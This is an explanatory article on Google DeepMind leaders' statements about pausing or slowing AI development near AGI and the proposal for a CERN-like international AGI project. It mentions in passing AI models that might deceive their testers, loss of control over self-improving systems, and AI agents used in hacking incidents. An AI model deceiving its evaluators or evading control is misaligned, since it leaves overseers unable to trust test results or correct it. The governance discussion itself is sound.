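# Google DeepMind's leaders on slowing down near AGI if others would

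## Google DeepMind, AGI and the idea of slowing down together

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and one of a handful of organisations that build the most capable AI models. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis ran it until August 2026 and now chairs it. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, within a few years. He has said the world should take the last steps towards AGI slowly, and that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too.

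The best-known statement of this position came in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulators and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, from the newsletter Nonzero, reprinted the exchange along with his qualification that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

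A leader of one of the strongest AI labs says he would stop near AGI if the others did too. The offer is vague. The leading labs do not agree on what AGI is, so it is unclear what "near AGI" means, and people use "pause" to mean several different things.

### The lab and its founders

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He had been a chess prodigy and a video-game developer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, for which he studied memory. He met Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, at University College London. Legg had written a doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and he still works at the lab as its chief AGI scientist. Suleyman has left and, as Gizmodo notes, now runs Microsoft's AI division, a competitor.

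The founders wanted to build general AI when few investors took the idea seriously. Their business plan had two steps, "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, that the first step meant building AGI (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Early on, the company had a couple of million dollars and the founders took no salary. Google bought it in 2014 for up to $650 million, according to press reports at the time.

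Two results made the lab famous under its new owner. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, later brought Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that the combined unit needed "to work with greater speed". Google DeepMind now builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features of its search engine. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In the same announcement, Hassabis handed the daily running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

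Google DeepMind is a division of a public company, and Hassabis cannot halt Gemini on his own. Kavukcuoglu oversees the models and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis has a good deal of influence, but when he says what he would advocate, he is not making a corporate pledge.

### What Hassabis means by AGI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He likes to illustrate the importance of "all" with the 1990s chess matches between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Hassabis was a student at the time, and he told Levin that Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive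 a car, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

Hassabis thinks an AGI must be capable of original thought, and he has proposed what he calls the Einstein test for it. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's discoveries, then see whether it could make the discovery unaided. Reports differ on the cut-off date and the discovery. In Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), the training data stops at 1911 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, written by 程 (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the cut-off is 1901 and the target is Einstein's 1905 papers. The QbitAI article also reports that Hassabis regards high scores on the industry's standard benchmarks as tuning for narrow tasks, well short of general intelligence.

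Other people set the bar lower. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival lab Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and has forecast systems "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Because of the word "almost", a system could meet that description and still fail at some things any person can do, or never have an original idea in physics. Another lab could therefore consider AGI to have arrived while Hassabis, by his own definition, did not.

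The difference bears directly on his offer, since the time to slow down, in his account, is when AGI comes close. Under a loose definition that time is now, or has already gone by. Under his own it still lies ahead, though less far than it did. In January 2026 Nonzero put his estimate at five to ten years. By October, in the profile that appeared as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected AGI in two to three years and gave his view from earlier in the year as three to five. (Free Press Journal points out that the earlier figures conflict from one outlet to the next, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Its direction is clear enough.)

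A strict definition also makes a slowdown hard to time. The Einstein test could show that AGI had arrived, but not that it was a year away, which is when a slowdown would have to begin. A model might also do a great deal of harm without being able to rediscover relativity. Hassabis accepts this. He wrote in July that frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, already cause problems for cybersecurity. In October, at a summit in Dublin, he called the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots" but said that current systems were still too weak to do major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots': Google DeepMind co-founder* (2026). His July essay partly addresses these problems, because the slowdown he sketched there would depend on how serious the situation had become and need not wait for AGI.

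### Four kinds of slowing

A unilateral pause is a halt by one lab or country that does not wait for others to stop. For example, Google might stop training its next Gemini model while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on. Hassabis dismissed this option at Davos.

In a conditional pause, a lab also stops training more capable models, but only if certain others stop too. Chang asked about this kind of pause. A lab that offers one gives up nothing until the others stop, and Nonzero, which otherwise preferred Hassabis to his rivals, called the offer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the others to agree. That is fair, but the offer can still be useful, because several labs might each be willing to stop if the rest did, and they won't know this unless their leaders say so.

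A slower pace means that work continues but takes longer. Hassabis told Levin that if he could have "waved a magic wand", he would have built AGI in a research facility something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best scientists checking each step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later. In the meantime, researchers would have turned parts of the technology into specialised tools like AlphaFold, so patients would not have had to wait for the cures. The pace can also drop without anyone deciding to slow down. Early in 2026, shortages of components such as memory chips were holding back the growth of AI systems. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", though welcoming a shortage does not commit a lab to anything.

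A delayed release, in which a company has a model but ships it late, is the weakest of the four, and from outside it can look like any of the others. Observers had expected a powerful new version, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June 2026, and it had still not appeared in early August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Yet that same week Hassabis was telling staff about good progress on Gemini 4. The safety review he proposed in July also belongs in this category. Labs would hand over their models up to 30 days before release, which could catch a dangerous model before the public got it but would not by itself slow the research.

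Even careful reporters confuse a pause with a slowdown. When Hassabis published the July essay, Semafor reported that he had called for government oversight and potentially "a mandated pause" on frontier research. Hassabis had written of "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary", and Semafor used the word "slowdown" later in the same article. A mandated pause would forbid the labs to train stronger models for a time, whereas under a coordinated slowdown they could keep training them at longer intervals.

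### Why a lab might want to slow, but not alone

Hassabis argues for slowing down mostly because he thinks researchers need more "time and space" than they now have to solve the technical dangers of AI, including the danger of losing control of systems that improve themselves. He thinks these dangers are solvable, but models are getting stronger faster than scientists can understand them. He told Levin that the leading scientists could not agree even on a short list of checks that a new model should pass. In April 2026 he told Fortune (2026) of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely "over the line" mattered far more than the commercial race.

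A lab that takes the time to make its model safer is at a disadvantage, because labs that skip the extra work get to market sooner. Hassabis calls this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. He also told Levin that the race was "pretty life or death" for the companies in it.

Many people in the industry also believe that a lead in AI tends to grow, since good models help engineers build better ones. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. On that view, a lab that paused for one generation of models might never catch up. Its leaders may also worry that stopping would leave the technology to less careful people. That worry is reasonable, but any lab that thinks itself more responsible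 than its rivals can share it, so all of them could use it to justify racing.

Shareholders also push against slowing down. Exame's *Nobel de Química deixa comando do DeepMind em reestruturação do Google* (2026) reports that the delayed Gemini model added to investors' concern that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell the day it announced its change of leadership, though news that senior engineers were leaving came out the same day and may have contributed as much to the fall. A deliberate halt with no end date would presumably worry investors more than one late product. Staff might also leave during a pause. Noam Shazeer, a top engineering executive, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, both went to rival labs that summer even though there was no pause.

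Stopping alone would still have some use. A lab that halts removes the risk from its own next model, and if it is in the lead, the most advanced systems arrive later. But it cannot prevent the lab in second place from reaching the same point afterwards, so the length of the delay depends on the size of its lead.

The United States and China are competing as well as the companies. Hassabis describes a "double race", one between firms and the other between states. An agreement among American labs would settle only part of the race between firms, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot could carry on. Some Americans also think their side ought to win the race between states. Amodei argued in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain lasting military superiority over authoritarian states. A government that accepted his argument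 would have little reason to stop while it was ahead. Hassabis was pessimistic about international agreement well before Davos. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he compared the problem to climate change, telling Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them and that the world seemed to find such agreement very difficult.

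## What Hassabis and Legg said before 2026

Hassabis was talking about slowing down nine years before Emily Chang asked him about it at Davos. His early remarks came at a safety conference and on DeepMind's podcast. In one of them, he suggested that DeepMind itself might pause and did not say that others had to do the same, which went further than his answer at Davos.

### Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers, philosophers and entrepreneurs at Asilomar, California. One session dealt with superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. The organisers asked what would probably happen if someone built human-level AI, and what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely. On 7 January Hassabis joined a panel of nine that included Elon Musk and the philosopher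 Nick Bostrom. All nine thought superintelligence was possible, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*.

Bostrom and Hassabis both wanted the last stretch of AI development to go slowly. Bostrom doubted that anyone could do much about the general speed of AI, because the first to reach superintelligence stood to gain so much. His best hope was that the leader would be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the critical moment. Hassabis instead wanted the most capable groups to set safety procedures jointly. According to a rough transcription in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he said they might "agree that we should verify these systems, and it's going to take 3 years".

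Bostrom's leader could slow down without anyone's consent if it had a long enough lead. Hassabis's plan does not depend on a lead, but it requires rivals to trust one another for three years. He recognized this difficulty and chose coordination when asked to name a core challenge to work on immediately. He described a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it does not add to a system's capabilities and may even limit them. He expected coordination to be hardest between governments.

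The conference also produced 23 principles for AI. One of them, headed "Race Avoidance" in the text on LegiScan, a site that tracks American legislation, is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. It does not address how fast they should work. Hassabis was requesting much more when he called for three years of joint checking.

### The grey zone, 2022

On 15 March 2022 DeepMind released *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, the last episode in a podcast series presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry. She asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," Hassabis replied. He said he had always imagined that as AI got closer to what he called the grey zone, the best course might be "to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems". Researchers could then analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps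 prove mathematically what they could and could not do.

Earlier in the conversation he had described the zone. He expected progress to be gradual until AI crossed some threshold, and thought systems would start to feel "interesting and strange" shortly before that. He was watching for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a system that came up with its own problem to solve. In 2022 he saw none of these.

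During the pause, Hassabis wanted the world's best scientists to work on the problem together, which he called "Avengers assembled" after the superhero films. He had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao, and he told Fry that the work was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

This was his plainest statement before 2026 about pausing. Fry had asked only about DeepMind, and he did not make his answer depend on other labs. That may mean less than it seems, since he said "potentially" and "might". ChatGPT had not yet started the commercial race, so he may not have been thinking about rivals.

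Under this plan, a lab might also start its analysis after AGI had arrived. It would be waiting for a system that could produce a lasting new theory, and such a system would come close to passing Hassabis's Einstein test for AGI. If the mathematics was more urgent than the Riemann hypothesis, there was a good case for starting it years before the grey zone.

It was also unclear whether DeepMind could have stopped if its parent company, Alphabet, objected. In 2021 Alphabet ended years of talks about giving the lab an independent legal structure, which was meant to keep any single company from controlling its AI. The lab had an internal ethics committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. When TIME asked her what would happen if DeepMind's leaders and Alphabet's disagreed, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet" (*DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging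 Caution*, 2023).

### Caution and speed, 2023 and 2024

Hassabis gave that magazine his own interview in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and it appeared on 12 January 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material, and urged his competitors to take more care.

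TIME described these remarks as calls for the AI race to slow down, but the words it quoted are milder. They concern how carefully companies handle powerful technology and do not ask for a halt. His concern had become more immediate, though. He thought AI was already "on the cusp" of producing tools that could badly damage civilisation, and that caution was therefore needed at once, even though AGI was still years off.

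The same article describes DeepMind's decision to publish Chinchilla, its early 2022 finding that developers were training many leading models inefficiently and could get more ability out of the same computing power. The finding would help any lab that read it, including careless ones, and DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing it would be unethical. Hassabis said one reason for publishing was that "we weren't the only people to know" about the effect. He later objected to a one-sided pause on much the same ground, that restraint achieves little when others can go ahead anyway. But this argument is easy to overuse, since a lab can rarely be sure how many of its rivals know what it knows.

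After ChatGPT took off, Hassabis's public remarks were mostly about speed. On 2 May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that progress had been incredible and "I don't see any reason why that progress is going to slow down" (Fortune, 2023). He thought it might even accelerate. This was a forecast and doesn't show whether he wanted that pace. Later that year, though, he told TIME that merging Google's two AI labs had been great because it "allows us to go faster".

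At the end of May 2023, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. It did not address the pace of AI development, and a person could sign it while believing that the safest course was for a responsible lab to reach AGI first.

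When Fry interviewed him again for the podcast in August 2024, Hassabis said he still thought an international project like CERN was the best path for the final few years before AGI. He did not ask for a slowdown in the meantime. He said regulators should be "nimble and light-footed", extend existing rules in fields such as health and transport, and make sure they understood and tested the most advanced systems. He thought new rules might make sense in a couple of years. He also thought the field lacked good tests for dangerous abilities and would have started with tests for deception, because a model that can deceive its testers makes every other test result unreliable. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to contain an AGI.

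He did favour delaying the release of open models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall if something goes wrong. He suggested that labs might openly release only models about a year behind the frontier, as Google was already roughly doing with its Gemma models. This slowed the spread of the technology but had no effect on how fast Google built the next Gemini.

Hassabis has also argued against a general moratorium. The date of his remarks is unclear, but he spoke of a moratorium as something already proposed. He said the whole world would have had to join, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought it could have made things worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power when the ban ended as a data centre has today. At present, he said,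 only a few organisations lead the field and their heads know one another, which gives them some chance of coordinating. He argued that after a moratorium the world would be at the mercy of whoever happened to move first.

The argument is strongest against a long pause that doesn't restrict chip production. A pause of several months would build up far less unused computing power, and one that also covered chips would build up less still. The three years of checking he proposed at Asilomar would have had the same drawback on a smaller scale, but he evidently thought that drawback worth accepting then.

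### Davos, Paris and the podcast, 2025

Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that a panel at Davos in January 2025 debated whether to slow AGI development for safety or speed it up for the benefits. Nothing connects Hassabis with either side of that debate, and there is no confirmed remark by him about slowing down at Davos that month.

In February 2025 Hassabis appeared on stage with Amodei in Paris during the AI summit. When the moderator asked whether the world would at some point wake up to the need for global norms, Hassabis said he hoped for "a 'CERN for AGI' type setup" for the last few steps, according to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*. Asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, he said he worried about such scenarios all the time and that the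 people leading the technology had "probably too much" responsibility. He wanted a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to monitor AI projects, including the riskier ones. He thought something like the UN would be the ideal governing body, but he did not think geopolitics would allow it.

Hassabis did not ask for a pause on that stage, and he seemed aware of how such a request would sound. He complained that people sometimes dismissed these fears as "Luddite thinking or deceleration". Amodei described a dilemma that any plan to slow down would have to address. If his company built too slowly, he said, authoritarian countries could win, and if it built too fast, the dangers Hassabis had described could prevail.

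In his interview with Axios the same week, Hassabis was firmer that other countries had to take part. He said the need for rules would grow as AGI came closer, "but it has to be international", because otherwise nations would compete. He had no specific plan for achieving this beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society, "hopefully, in time". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing communiqué on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments.

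Two months later an interviewer asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. He named international standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI" (Perrigo 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Earlier in the conversation he had said that the world would not act together quickly enough on climate change and needed new technology, including AI, to come to the rescue like "the cavalry". So he was counting on countries to cooperate over AI even though he wanted AI partly to make up for their poor cooperation. Slowing down would also delay the cures and clean energy he expects from AI.

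Fry returned to the subject in the last 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. She read back Hassabis's earlier remark that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, and asked whether something had been lost by not taking the slower route. "I think we lost and gained something," he said. He said he had planned the step-by-step approach, which he also described to Levin, since before DeepMind existed. Chatbots had instead created a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and even states, he said, which made rigorous science harder. The gains he listed were more money for the field, public access to systems only a few months behind the best, and governments that understood AI better as a result.

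She then asked whether it would take an incident for people to see the need for international collaboration. He hoped not. He thought business customers would help, because a company hiring an AI agent wants to know its limits and will avoid "cowboy" suppliers. That gives labs a reason to make their agents behave, but customers have no similar reason to care whether a supplier is training its next model too quickly. If rogue states or groups still caused an accident, he hoped it would be "medium-sized" and serve as a warning, after which countries might agree at least on basic standards.

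### Legg's part

Legg has said much less than Hassabis about the pace of AI development. He gave a talk at the Asilomar session in 2017 and signed the extinction statement in 2023, but his known public remarks from these years are mainly about when AGI will arrive and what it will do. On the DeepMind podcast in February 2022, he put the odds of AGI by around 2030 at about even, a view he said he had always held. In late 2025 he told Fry, again for Google DeepMind, that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit and that AI would far exceed it. He also told her that an economy in which people exchange labour for resources would not work the same way after AGI, and Hassabis said Legg was leading the lab's work on that question. Legg does not seem to have said whether he would delay AGI, or on what terms.

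### What changed

In most of these remarks, the time to slow down was when AGI came close, but Hassabis described that moment differently from year to year. In 2022 it was when systems began to feel strange and have original ideas. By 2025 it was the "final steps", which nobody had defined. At the end of 2025 he also said an accident might finally bring countries together. A lab could at least have looked for original ideas in its own models. An accident would be obvious to everyone, but the harm would already have been done.

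At Asilomar, Hassabis wanted to involve the leading AI groups. In 2022 he wanted the best mathematicians and scientists, and in 2025 governments as well. This made the task harder, because a few labs whose heads know each other can reach an agreement that a hundred governments probably cannot. He had earlier asked for three years of verification and mathematical proof, but by December 2025 he was asking only for an agreement on "high-level basic standards". The purpose was still to understand and control the systems before they became too powerful, but basic standards would help with that far less than a pause to study them.

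Hassabis was calling for coordination by at least 2017, when he proposed that the leading groups agree on their checks together. His 2022 answer to Fry did not include this idea, but in 2025 he said that rules had to be international. He did not explicitly say in these remarks that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too, but he did say so in January 2026, when Chang asked him.

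## The proposal for an international project like CERN

When Chang asked about a pause, Hassabis brought up his old idea of an international laboratory like CERN. The idea is his main explanation of what researchers would do with the time if everyone agreed to slow down.

### What Hassabis has in mind

The project would bring together leading researchers from around the world for only the last few steps, or the last few years, before AGI. Until then the labs would presumably go on competing and selling products.

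Hassabis wants the project to include philosophers, social scientists and economists as well as engineers. In the Bloomberg interview, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes, he said the group would "figure out what we want from this technology" and how to use it for everyone's benefit. He had told Perrigo in 2025 that even if AGI made energy and materials almost free, people would still have to share out the gains and find some purpose in life beyond their jobs, and he thought this would take "great new philosophers". He has not explained whether the non-engineers would have a vote or only advise. This matters for the pace of development because advisers could not make the project wait.

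Hassabis has not explained which countries would join, who would pay or who would own the finished system. On a 2024 podcast, he said he did not expect one AGI to serve the whole world. He said countries would cooperate until they had found safe designs, and then different people and nations could have their own systems.

The largest gap in the proposal concerns the companies. If Google, OpenAI and the rest kept training their own models, the joint laboratory would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one. The plan makes sense only if the companies stop doing the same work separately, so it needs the same agreement a pause would need, as well as a treaty, a budget and a site.

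### The institutions around it

Hassabis usually mentions CERN alongside other international bodies. In October 2023, a week before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he suggested to The Guardian starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research and reports to governments. The next step would be "a Cern for AI safety", and "one day" there might be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit AI systems. He added that none of these analogies was "directly applicable".

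By the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis was proposing a "CERN for AGI" instead of a laboratory for AI safety. He still wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and, ideally, a body like the UN. The change from safety to AGI matters because companies could keep racing while a laboratory worked on AI safety, whereas a laboratory that built AGI would have to replace their separate efforts.

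The Paris remarks suggest that the laboratory would build AGI, the inspectors would watch for anyone building it elsewhere, and the governing body would decide what to do about it. Inspection may be the hardest of these roles to reproduce for AI. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and they can weigh and count uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. Large data centres are easier to find, so they are the most likely targets for inspection.

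Hassabis already doubted in Paris that geopolitics would allow a UN-like body. By July 2026 he was proposing a watchdog led by the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Why CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN, near Geneva, through a convention signed in 1953 that took effect in 1954. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* explains that they chose Switzerland for its neutrality and so that scientists from many countries could come. Member states pay according to the size of their economies, and each has one vote on the governing council. The convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

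These rules suit particle physics. Accelerators cost more than most countries would spend alone, so each member gets access to a machine it could not have built. Nobody loses when a neighbour learns about the Higgs boson, which CERN's researchers discovered in 2012, so members give up very little by accepting openness and the military ban.

Applying the same rules to AGI would require large sacrifices, the first of them financial. The Higgs boson has no commercial market, while AI is the main product of several firms and a growing part of Google's business. Hassabis has described the industry as "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to Stanford GSB (2026). A joint project could license its inventions cheaply to member states, as CERN does with some of its own. But CERN's inventions are by-products, while the AGI laboratory's main result would be its most valuable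 asset.

Banning military use would be harder still, because a system with all the abilities of the human brain would be useful to any army, while CERN's work has little military use. Google's own record shows how such a promise can weaken. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the lab's AI would never be used for military purposes, but Perrigo reports that Google now sells that AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Hassabis denied having compromised, saying that the world had become more dangerous, that capable models were now widely available anyway, and that helping with cyber defence and biosecurity was a "moral duty". Governments could use the same reasons to justify leaving a non-military AGI project or secretly copying its work.

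The project would also have to drop CERN's duty to publish. Hassabis already wants labs to hold back their newest models from open release, and AGI would be the most dangerous model to release. The laboratory would need the security of a weapons programme while admitting scientists from rival countries.

Private firms also hold most of the computing power. Physicists went to CERN to use its accelerator, but AI researchers who want the largest computers already have a reason to stay at Google or OpenAI. So a joint laboratory would have to build its own computers or persuade the companies to hand theirs over.

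Finally, CERN's member states had little to fear from rival laboratories. The Soviet bloc opened its own joint nuclear institute at Dubna in 1956, and American accelerators competed with CERN's for decades, but the most anyone stood to lose was scientific prestige, such as a Nobel Prize. If governments believe that the first AGI could bring lasting military or economic superiority, they have to worry about every laboratory outside an international AGI project.

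These changes leave little of the original. The comparison is still useful for a narrower point, that governments have paid for decades for a scientific project that none of them controls.

### Safety research or building AGI

Google DeepMind researchers had already considered a CERN for AI in some detail. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of international body. Three of its eleven authors worked at the lab, and the others included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage of OpenAI.

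| Proposed body | Existing models | What it would do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Set standards, help countries adopt them, possibly monitor compliance | AI changes faster than standards; states may not join |
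| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Dangerous uses could spread; poorer countries lack infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; ITER, the international fusion reactor | Bring leading researchers together for safety research | Access to companies' models; loss of safety staff from the labs |

Only the AI Safety Project is based on CERN, and it would not build frontier models. It would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and its researchers would study models that companies agreed to share, to learn how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Governments would not have to run it. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, the AGI labs and civil society groups to start it.

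Companies could keep racing while the Safety Project ran, so it would be much easier to set up than Hassabis's laboratory but much less useful for slowing development. It could still prepare for a slowdown by settling, before anyone agreed to stop, which checks a new model should pass.

Ho and colleagues proposed that the Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, develop frontier AI. Its main purpose would be to spread the technology's benefits by obtaining systems from existing developers or paying for new ones. They also suggested, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition with strong AI might calm a race between states, because falling behind would matter less to a country that could share the coalition's technology. This is closer to Hassabis's idea, but the proposal does not require the leading labs to stop building AGI separately.

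Two people can both support a "CERN for AI" and want quite different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of its form or purpose and identified five separate concepts. It recommended judging the value of each with a method from business strategy that examines the competitive forces around an organisation. Assessing them separately seems right, since an institution that shares computers with universities is very different from one that holds the world's only AGI.

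### The objections

A single AGI project would concentrate a great deal of power, since whoever controlled its council or its building might control the most capable system in the world. One reply is that the current arrangement also concentrates power, in a few company heads whom the public did not choose. Amodei, on stage with Hassabis in Paris, said that decisions of this kind were too big for any one person. On a council, member states would at least have to debate them with one another.

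Hassabis's other answer, that everyone could have their own AGI once safe designs existed, would reduce the concentration of power but create a different problem. Ho and colleagues warn that distributing powerful general-purpose systems could spread dangerous capabilities. An AGI that stays under human control may still help someone make a weapon. The project would have to solve misuse as well as loss of control before it could safely distribute AGI.

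An international body meant to slow AGI development might also be slow to notice a danger, change a bad rule or respond to a secret competitor. ITER, the fusion reactor that some three dozen countries are building in France, is many years behind schedule. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about standards, which international organisations tend to agree on slowly while AI advances quickly. They suggest that small groups of leading states could deal with urgent risks first and that wider membership matters more for lasting agreement. An AGI laboratory could therefore have a rule that lets it stop work quickly but requires more time to approve continuing, though a member that expected to gain from AGI would probably resist that rule.

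Theft is another risk, since any scientist with full access to a model might copy it or learn enough to build another. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing up information and reviewing work internally. They note that outsiders can design many safety tests without seeing a model's inner workings, and that research that does require seeing them may not need the newest model. These measures suit a safety laboratory better than one that builds AGI, where at least some of the staff must have full access to the newest model. But one heavily guarded site might be easier to protect than half a dozen companies, provided the companies had really stopped developing AGI themselves.

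The most common objection is that the project will never happen. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, told Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei did not defend the idea. He said that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to reach. He preferred to stop selling chips to those adversaries.

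Hassabis had already conceded much of this in 2025, when he told Axios that the apparent decline in international cooperation "doesn't bode well". His answer is that governments do not yet understand what AGI would do, and he said in Paris that once they do, there will be "a better basis for international cooperation". That may be true, but a government that understood how much power AGI might bring could just as easily decide to get it first.

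CERN's history is somewhat encouraging, because West Germany joined its recent enemies as a founding member less than ten years after the Second World War. But nearly all the founders were western European democracies, and the Soviet Union stayed out. CERN is therefore a precedent for a project among friendly countries, which Ho and colleagues call a governance club. Such a club can make decisions more easily, though they warn that it may find it harder to enlist other countries later. It would also not meet Hassabis's condition that countries outside the West take part.

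A closer precedent for his plan is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to own or control dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. Ho and colleagues list it among the models for their Collaborative. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them eliminated first, and the plan failed. The leader in AI would also have to decide when to give up its advantage, and the others would have the same reason to doubt its promise to do so.

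### What governments have done with the idea

No government is known to have taken up Hassabis's version in 2025 or 2026, but the European Union has used the CERN name. At the same Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe wanted "to replicate the success of CERN" and announced plans for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing and running advanced models. Swissinfo reports a cost of €200 billion, though that probably covers all the EU's AI investment plans.

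A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the scheme was normally for EU countries. Even Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might be left out. Swissinfo's longer Japanese version of the article, *EUの「AI版CERN」構想 スイスは蚊帳の外？*, adds that CERN concentrates on basic research, while the EU also wants innovation and production and plans to spread resources across a network of member states and private partners. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has campaigned for a CERN for AI, told Swissinfo that the EU could not succeed alone and should admit other countries.

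The Czech bid shows how far the scheme has moved from the original. ČT24's *Vláda schválila projekt podpory vybudování velkého datového centra* reports that a private company, České Radiokomunikace, would own and operate a gigafactory in Prague and pay about 70 billion of the 100 billion crowns it would cost. The Czech state and the Commission would contribute about 15 billion each. Public bodies, universities and start-ups would use the computing power. The EU expects to choose the winners at the end of 2026.

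CERN itself announced an AI project in October 2026, but it is unrelated to controlling AGI. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model for physics*, CERN is working with the French company Mistral on a model that learns from billions of simulated particle collisions and should help physicists identify particles.

Governments have made more progress on the first step of the sequence Hassabis proposed in 2023. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI, roughly like the IPCC. Such a panel can tell governments how close AGI seems to be, but it has no power over the labs.

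### Would it slow anything down?

Hassabis thinks a joint project would allow more time, but the ten extra years he described to Levin depend on no rival being about to overtake it. If the labs actually stopped their separate work, they would no longer have their main reason to hurry, and they could spend months studying a model without losing customers.

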